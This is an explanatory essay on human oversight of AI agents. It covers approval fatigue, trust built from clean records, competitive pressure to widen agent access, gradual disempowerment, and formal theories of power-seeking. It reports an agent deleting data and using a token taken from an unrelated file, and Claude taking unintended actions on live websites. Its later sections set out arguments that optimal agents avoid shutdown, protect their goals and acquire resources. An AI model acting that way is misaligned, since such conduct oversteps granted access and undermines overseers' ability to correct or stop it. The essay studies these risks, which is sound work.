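Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make people careful about its actions. Of 105 developers who told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a survey of 203 people. Developers can still read code after the agent has written it, but a command may delete a file or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

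Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who are more immersed in agents probably hear about more incidents and also approve more prompts without close review, in ways the adjustment didn't fully capture. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about them would fix the problem.

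Fatigue is not the only reason people approve too much. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had about 200 people train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. Each person answered only 20 permission questions, five of which included data the task did not need. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns, to make them more cautious, and warned them that the assistant might request unnecessary data. Even so, 97% shared unneeded data at least once.

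Much of this oversharing came from misjudging what the task required. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still did so about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. They were much more careful with sensitive data. They often withheld social security numbers even when the task needed them, but overshared the name of a workspace, which probably seemed harmless, in 89% of cases. The questions were hypothetical, so no real data was at risk, but the results suggest that people would grant some excess access even if they never got tired.

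People do much better than Anthropic's testers under some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

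Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions, so reading the prompts soon proved useful. The actions were also easier to judge than shell commands. Anyone can understand a public post announcing that they are travelling, for example, and only 21% approved it. The outcome still wasn't very safe, because participants approved about 40% of the overreaching actions. Some of these were mild, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

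Yan asked another group to set standing rules before the day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached. Claude Code users, by contrast, often write rules that allow almost everything. The two groups differ in many ways, but one would expect this pattern if people start out wanting to decide each case and give up after enough prompts.

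A third group in Yan's study had an automated reviewer that referred doubtful actions to the user. The reviewer correctly referred all seven overreach actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. An automated check can therefore identify every bad action and still fail to stop many of them if a person makes the final decision. This matters for Claude Code too, because the agent sometimes asks the user to authorise an action that auto mode has blocked.

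### Where human review may still work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary language. The user also knows better than anyone what the work is supposed to achieve, and rejecting a bad plan early saves time, whereas refusing a command usually makes the work take longer.

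The gap suggests but doesn't prove that people review plans well. If 39% of plans were wrong and only 3% of commands were, equally careful review would produce the same two figures. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic did not put a dangerous step into anyone's plan, so its experiment can't show whether people would have noticed one.

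I think the evidence supports having people check whether the agent has understood the job, but gives little reason to rely on them to spot one harmful command among hundreds. Reviewing the plan can't replace checks during the work, though. The PocketOS agent didn't decide to delete anything until partway through the task, so even a careful reader of its plan would probably have found nothing to object to.

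A person could instead review only the few actions that would be hard to undo. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its testers' results. Reviewing five such requests a day at two minutes each would take ten minutes, compared with 50 minutes for reading 200 short prompts. Each request would have to describe the action's effect, such as "permanently delete the live customer database and its backups", because a reviewer may not understand the command even with two minutes to read it.

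## How trust and competition extend an agent's authority

Deployers often learn what they can trust an agent with by using it. An assistant that has posted the right calendar slots every morning for months seems safe enough to send the invitations too, and later to answer routine mail. Managers reasonably treat new staff in much the same way. But a run of successes justifies less trust than it seems to when failures are rare and serious.

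### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its sessions, and one session has no effect on the next. The chance of n sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

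After 300 clean sessions, the failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. If a failure costs 50,000 dollars, that rate means an expected loss of 500 dollars a session. If the agent saves 20 dollars a session, the deployer has seen 6,000 dollars of savings and no losses, but still can't rule out an average net loss of 480 dollars a session. For the savings to cover the risk, the agent must fail less than once in 2,500 sessions. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 7,500 clean sessions, or six years at five sessions per working day.

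The 1% is the pessimistic end of the range. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely would now estimate about 0.33%, which still costs 166 dollars a session. A deployer with good evidence from elsewhere can start from a much lower figure. If 1,000 customers of the same vendor each had 300 clean sessions, the upper limit would be 0.001%, or 50 cents a session, and the agent would be well worth having. This estimate holds only if the customers give the agent similar work and access, and report failures honestly.

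Most deployers don't have records like that and rely on their own experience, which is often misleadingly good. If an agent fails once in 500 sessions, its failures cost 100 dollars a session on average, but 55% of deployers will see no failure in 300 sessions. Those deployers are also the most likely to give the agent more access.

An assistant's track record becomes less relevant when it gets more access. After three hundred sessions in which the assistant only read a calendar, a user has very little evidence of how often it would send a damaging email, because it had no way to send one.

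### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation keeps learning from success in this way. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions breaking it becomes normal. She studied the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*. For years engineers had recorded hot gas eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and every safe return seemed to confirm that some erosion was acceptable. NASA compared new damage with damage it had already accepted, so its standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it.

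*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that a slipping launch schedule had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the cold could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan thought that the managers were competent and that they sincerely believed the launch was safe.

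The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI agents. He writes, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that companies gradually become less cautious or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. Attacks are a further problem for the 3/n rule, which assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. Attackers have more to gain once an agent can pay invoices, so a clean record from before it could do so doesn't measure the new risk.

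The closest parallel to widening an agent's permissions is probably MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. According to Barkett and colleagues, it began as a minor system that pushed the nose down only on the rare occasions when the plane was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded the system's authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both planes crashed before the pilots could override it.

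The MCAS case shows that separately approved changes can add up to far more authority than anyone approved at the start. A deployer reviewing a new permission should therefore consider everything the agent could do with it, alone or combined with the permissions it already has. The comparison has limits, since MCAS wasn't an AI agent. Boeing also widened its authority before the plane carried passengers, so a good record in service can't have been the reason.

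Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can't show how often relaxing a rule ends badly. They picked disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and nobody investigates when a company drops a pointless rule and nothing goes wrong. Some rules for agents are surely too strict. The researchers recommend treating past success as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for new safety evidence with each more capable generation of AI.

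### How Claude Code users changed their oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best available data on how people's trust in an agent changes with use. The company published it in February, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

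Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn as the time from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. This growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. It suggests that users were also building trust and trying more ambitious tasks.

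The comparison by experience doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it. Some of the rise may also come from users discovering a setting they would have liked earlier if they had known about it.

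Anthropic thinks people give models less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet even the longest turns lasted only about 42 minutes. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

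If Anthropic is right, many users are losing useful work by being too cautious, and the rise in automatic approval partly corrects this. The 3/n rule supports that conclusion in low-stakes work. If an agent works on a disposable copy of a project and its worst failure would cost 100 dollars, about 15 clean sessions are enough to justify automatic approval that saves 20 dollars a session, and a developer who still approves every command after 300 such sessions is wasting time.

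But the two durations are hard to compare, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, and a model may do the same work much faster. A 50% success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the model does when it fails. And an agent can work for a long time without having broad access. It can run for 45 minutes in a sealed test environment where it can't touch anything valuable, whereas the PocketOS agent did its damage in seconds. People may well be giving agents too much access while letting them work for too little time.

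Anthropic also argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's later experiment makes this argument more plausible, because if people approve most dangerous commands anyway, replacing approval prompts with occasional monitoring may not reduce protection much.

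It's less clear how much protection monitoring gives. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, noting that experienced users don't step in much more often. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In 32% of cases users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and in 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Users seem to be steering the work, which is valuable, rather than guarding against harm.

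Monitoring also fails when the harm is quick and permanent, because the user sees the action only after it has started. Such actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Only 0.8% of tool calls made through Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible.

An agent can also gain access by asking for it. In about 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped to consult the user, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access. This is much better than taking a token from an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did, because a person gets to decide. But that person is halfway through a task and wants it finished, so they may not consider whether a narrower credential would do.

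### Why systems that act replace systems that advise

A deployer could avoid much of this by limiting the AI to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this for advanced AI and called it "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such restraint won't last, because systems that act will outperform systems that advise. Despite the title, the argument works even if the software has no desires, because the pressure to let AI act comes from the people who build and buy it.

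One argument for giving an agent more authority is speed. If human review takes half the time of a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. As the AI gets faster, review takes a larger share of the time. Suppose an analysis takes the AI nine minutes and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part shrinks to about five seconds, and approval takes 92% of the total time. Removing the approval would have saved 10% of the time before, but now it would make the process about 12 times faster.

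People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because agents can choose what data to collect, run experiments and learn from the results instead of relying on what people give them. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. In principle, the best agent can't be worse than the best adviser, because it can always choose to only give advice.

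This last argument ignores what it costs to build an agent and clean up after its mistakes. Many of Gwern's examples also happen during training, such as a program selecting which images to learn from. They show that making choices helps a system learn, but they give a company no reason to connect the finished product to its payroll. The argument about speed is stronger, though it mainly explains why deployers stop requiring approval. A trading program can buy and sell in microseconds even if it has a fixed loss limit and can't move money out of the account.

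Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. Gwern also accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, could slow or prevent the adoption of agents in some fields. So far the shift towards agents has been strong but uneven. In Anthropic's February data, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field had more than a few percent. In software, people can easily test an agent's work and undo many of its mistakes, so fields such as law and medicine may not adopt agents as fast.

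Gwern points out that people grow complacent about advice too, so limiting an AI to advice doesn't guarantee that a person stays in charge either. If drivers follow every instruction from a navigation app, the app determines where they go almost as surely as if it were steering the cars.

### Why competing firms widen access

A firm may give its agents more authority than it would like because a rival might do so first. Suppose two online shops, A and B, are deciding whether to give agents wide access, which would let them change customers' orders without approval. In this invented example, each shop earns 100 if both keep access narrow. Wide access saves a shop 10, and wins it another 20 from its rival if the rival keeps access narrow. Each shop that widens access causes an expected harm of 40, of which the shop bears 15 and its customers and other outsiders bear 25.

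| Shop A's access | Shop B's access | A earns | B earns | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wide | Narrow | 115 | 80 | 25 |
| Narrow | Wide | 80 | 115 | 25 |
| Wide | Wide | 95 | 95 | 50 |

A and B each earn 15 more with wide access, whatever the other does. So both widen access and earn 95, although they would have earned 100 if neither had. Outsiders lose another 50.

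This result requires both competition and harm to outsiders. Without a rival, a shop would keep access narrow, because wider access would save it 10 but make it bear 15 of the harm. If each shop had to bear the full harm of 40, it would keep access narrow even with a rival, because it could gain at most 30 from widening it. This is the basic case for making deployers liable for the harm their agents cause.

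The shops might also agree to hold back. If they compete year after year and can see each other's settings, a shop that widens access gains 15 this year but loses 5 in every later year, once its rival has followed. Holding back pays if the shops value next year's profit at 75% or more of this year's. In practice, rivals can rarely see a firm's permissions, and an agreement among fifty firms is much harder to keep than one between two. Firms may not even want an agreement. If each shop bore less than 10 of the harm, both would earn more with wide access than with narrow, and only the outsiders who bore the rest would have a reason to object.

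The model assumes that wide access saves money and attracts customers. A shop whose agent cancels the wrong orders will lose business, so it bears more of the harm itself. But customers can only punish failures they notice and can trace to the shop, and they often can't do either when their data leaks.

### When people withhold or take back authority

Many deployers limit their agents' authority. Anthropic estimated in February that 80% of tool calls through its public interface came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The true share with direct human oversight is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none. The longest Claude Code turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of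 users doubled and people moved from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Some companies have reduced their agents' authority. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Anthropic reports that the automated check has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Engineers who used to bypass the checks now have agents with less authority, without having to approve every command. Anthropic also designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

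Other withdrawals came only after trouble. Railway delayed its deletions after the PocketOS incident, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026 after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Authority is also harder to reduce than to extend, even for a deployer who regrets granting it, because people's work may have come to depend on it. Some GitHub workflows probably depended on write access in this way.

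### Could a whole society hand over control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument about competition from firms to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever tried to take it. People and institutions would hand over control themselves, one useful step at a time. The scenario therefore does not support the claim that AI systems seek power.

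Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and spending. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs a productive population, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Voting and boycotts give people some explicit control, but Kulveit and colleagues think this need for human work may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

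Competition could then push companies to give AI systems more authority. A company lets AI systems choose its suppliers because they decide faster, and rivals that insist on close human oversight fall behind. As AI does more of the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. The state depends more on taxing AI profits and has less reason to care what citizens want, much as governments funded by oil can often neglect theirs. Companies that have grown rich on AI lobby against limits on it.

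Repairing one part can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but the government they rely on no longer depends on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that important work could begin to drift away from what people want well before AI replaces workers. People would first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and the drift would begin if those teams won while their work reflected human values less faithfully.

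*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A company that depends on AI agents but could rehire staff within a year is still some way from that. Competition explains why firms delegate to AI, but a scenario of permanent disempowerment also needs a reason why nobody could reverse that delegation.

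In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that if AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to their owners, and that even if AI systems did earn wages, states could tax those wages heavily. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people who remain firmly in control. One reply is that people can keep formal ownership while losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the country spends it. However, English kings lost their power through civil war, deposition and the threat of more, so this is a poor example of people losing control without noticing.

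Davidson's objection seems right about the small group at the top, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their owners want. But people without capital or useful labour would lose most of their influence either way, and Davidson agrees that competition could cause this without anyone plotting a coup.

He also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, since a well-aligned system might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced. That depends on whom the system serves, because an AI that faithfully carries out a ministry's instructions can make the ministry more powerful and harder for citizens to challenge. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its operator asked.

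A gradual process also leaves time to respond, and Davidson expects leaders to use it. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. His personal guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. His reasoning is fairly convincing for the leaders, who would be protecting themselves, but they have much less reason to protect people outside their group, as with the two shops.

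In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes the social forces that speed up the loss of control but leaves out those that would slow it down. When people see their jobs and influence disappearing, they organise, strike and vote for restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that a state with AI-run surveillance and security forces could predict unrest and suppress it. But a state could only do that safely late in the process, once it no longer needed its citizens' work or military service. Until then people would have considerable leverage, so the objection is strongest for the early stages. Jedlička doesn't conclude that resistance would make everything safe, and expects conflict over AI to cause serious disruption of its own.

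Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the work a limit prevents, the more a company gains by getting around it, and a country that adopts strict limits on its own may fall behind countries that don't.

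## Is power useful for almost any goal?

In gradual disempowerment, people hand control to AI systems that never try to take it. The claim that AI systems would try to take control rests on a different argument, that some things, such as staying in operation or having more money, help an agent achieve almost any goal.

If different goals require the same means, one can predict the means without knowing the goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a huge alien structure full of superconducting power cables. A visitor couldn't tell whether its builders had been making cars or computers, but could still guess that the structure served some purpose, because either job would require moving materials and energy efficiently.

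### From Omohundro to Bostrom

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

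Omohundro thought agents would also protect their goals. An agent that loves books would resist a change that made it want to burn them, because its future self would then work against what it wants now. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate and reveal it to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

Omohundro assumes that capable systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economics. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, and chooses the action with the highest average score (its expected utility). His reason was that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. A system that can modify itself would have a reason to remove such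 inconsistencies.

Bostrom added his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system might not want anything people would recognise as sensible, and instrumental convergence would be one of the few ways to predict what it would do. Bostrom listed five things that would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations: survival, keeping its final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

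He gave exceptions for most of them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a rock to settle on, and then digests part of its own brain. Resources may not be worth collecting for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces equally strong rivals. But even an agent with a modest goal may seek extra resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use them to count the paperclips again and again, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

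Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power itself. Later writers used "power" as a general term for most of what was on these lists, since survival, knowledge and resources all increase what an agent can bring about. To prove anything about power, they had to define it more precisely.

### How to measure power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power using the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, and an action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

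Suppose a robot at a junction can take one of two paths. One leads to an off switch, and once the robot is off, it stays off. The other leads to a hall with doors to a workshop, a kitchen and a garage, and the robot stays permanently in whichever room it enters. "Go to the hall, then enter the kitchen" is a policy. It is optimal if the kitchen has a high enough reward, but a different reward function could make going to the off switch optimal.

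Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full value. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent starting there can expect if it follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

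V*(s) measures how well the agent can do from state s if its goal is the reward function R. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total back into a reward per step. Averaging over many reward functions then gives the agent's ability to achieve goals in general. A state has a lot of power if an agent could do well from it whatever its goal was.

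Suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that has been switched off can only get the reward of the off state, so its power is the average of that reward, 1/2. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rooms, so its power is the average of the highest of three random numbers.

The general formula takes two steps. The chance that all n random numbers are below x is x^n, because each is below x with chance x. The average of the highest number is 1 minus the area under x^n between 0 and 1:

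expected best reward = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This gives 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, so the robot has more power in the hall than when it is off. Each new option adds less than the one before. The second room raises power by about 0.17, and the hundredth by only about 0.0001. An agent that already has many options would therefore gain little from one more, on average, and even a small drawback could outweigh that gain.

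The robot's choice at the junction is a separate calculation, which assumes the robot is patient enough that only the state it ends up in matters. It can reach four end states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The off state is best for a quarter of reward functions, so the other three quarters favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms plus the off state, 99% would. The robot has not been given a goal of surviving; it avoids shutdown because one of the other states usually has the highest reward.

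These fractions depend on how we count end states. If someone could switch the robot off in any of the three rooms, and the reward function could distinguish between the three shutdowns, there would be six end states. Half of them would be shutdowns, so only half of all reward functions would favour staying on. We can't determine mathematically whether a goal is likely to distinguish between ways of being off, because that depends on the agent.

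### What Turner and colleagues proved

Real reward functions are not random numbers, so Turner and colleagues wanted results that do not assume they are. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second.

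In the robot example, more shuffles favour the hall than the off switch. If a shuffle gives the off state the highest reward, swapping that reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, so the robot should go to the hall. Each shuffle that favours the off switch therefore has its own partner that favours the hall. The shuffles in which the workshop or the garage is best also favour the hall, and they are not partners of any shuffle that favours the off switch.

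If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. The hall is the better path in 18 of these, and the off state is better in the other 6. If three end states have a reward of 1 and the last has 0, there are only four distinct arrangements. In three of them, the off state and two of the rooms have a reward of 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either path. In the fourth, only the hall leads to a reward of 1. So "most" can mean that a large majority of reward functions favor the hall, or it can mean that nearly all of them favor neither path.

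"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has two main results. The first is that a state with more options has more power for most reward functions. A state has more options than another if it offers a copy of everything the other offers, after relabelling, and usually something extra. The second result is that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. This result covers many more environments when the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, because the copy then only has to match the situations in which the agent could stay indefinitely.

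The argument applies to shutdown in particular. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power, as a counterexample shows. In a small environment, one route leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and another to a place with a power of 2/3. The first place gives access to three end states, and the second gives quicker access to two of the same three. If rewards are random, the second place is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the first would be a detour.

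The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to make the best use of its position. Anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has some policy that picks the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version of their measure based on the best policy the agent knows. Under that version, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its surroundings, and it might have more power in a place with a few obvious options than in one with many options it would never find.

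Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their environment. The theorems also count every shuffled version of a reward function equally, but the people who design reward functions try to pick good ones.

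### Four ways to rank power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a more general result, so he doesn't assume that an agent adds up rewards over time or that its environment has any particular structure. He does assume that it maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that every advanced system would have to. The agent's goals are random in a loose sense: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it likes, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

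Tarsney treats an agent's power in a given position as the range of lotteries it can choose from. A lottery here is a set of chances for the possible outcomes. For example, one plan might give a 70% chance of the first outcome and 30% of the second, and another might reverse them. Tarsney compares two positions, A and B, in four ways.

| Ranking | A has more power than B if | Choice of an agent with random goals |
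|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A extends a relabelled copy of B's lotteries in every direction | More likely to choose A than B |

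Keys are a simple example of inclusion. Suppose one key opens the kitchen and the garage, and a second key opens those two rooms and the workshop. An agent that likes the workshop best will take the second key. An agent that prefers the kitchen or the garage can use either key, so it has no reason to favour the first. If it chooses at random, and each of the three rooms is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, the agent will take the second key two thirds of the time.

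Interiority is harder to satisfy. Money might satisfy it if an agent could use the money to improve its chances at whatever it was trying to do. The agent would then do strictly better in the richer position whatever its goal, so there would be no ties and it would be almost certain to choose that position.

The two permuted rankings allow comparisons between different outcomes. A key to the kitchen and the garage gives as much power as a key to two other rooms, even though they open different doors. This makes many more positions comparable, but it weakens what one can prove. In Tarsney's counterexample, A offers two lotteries and B only one:

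| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A's first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A's second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A has more power under permuted inclusion. But the chance of the third outcome is always 1/6, and B gives the best chance of the first outcome. An agent will therefore choose B if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and A if it prefers the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so A's extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to choose A than B. Permuted interiority avoids this problem because, under that condition, A's extra lotteries improve on the copy of B's lottery for every goal.

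Tarsney also uses the rankings to support some of the older claims. Survival is better by inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information is never worse than none, because the agent can ignore it. General resources such as money or computing power may come close to interiority, although some goals are hard to buy. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit either ranking exactly, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others.

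### Why there is no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that an agent with random goals would always tend to choose the one with more power. Such a measure would be more useful, but it would require knowing more about the agent's goals.

His proof compares two positions, each with three possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can remove one outcome, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. In the second, it can favour one outcome, giving it a chance of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each.

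Suppose an agent is easy to please and gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while favouring a good one gives it 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. Another agent is hard to please and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/2, while favouring the good one gives it 3/5.

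| | Remove one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome, two good | 1 | 4/5 |
| One good outcome, two bad | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent is better off removing an outcome, while the hard-to-please agent is better off favouring one. If almost all agents were easy to please, a random agent would nearly always choose the power to remove, and the reverse holds if almost all were hard to please. Tarsney's conditions on random goals allow both cases, so any ranking that puts one position above the other is wrong for some population of agents.

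Knowing more about the agents' goals can settle which option is better. Let the worst outcome be worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. Removing the worst gives an expected value of (1 + m)/2, and favouring the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removing the worst is better whenever m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, like the robot's rewards, this is true for two thirds of agents. Turner and colleagues' measure can rank everything because it requires someone to specify which reward functions to average over, and a different choice could reverse the ranking.

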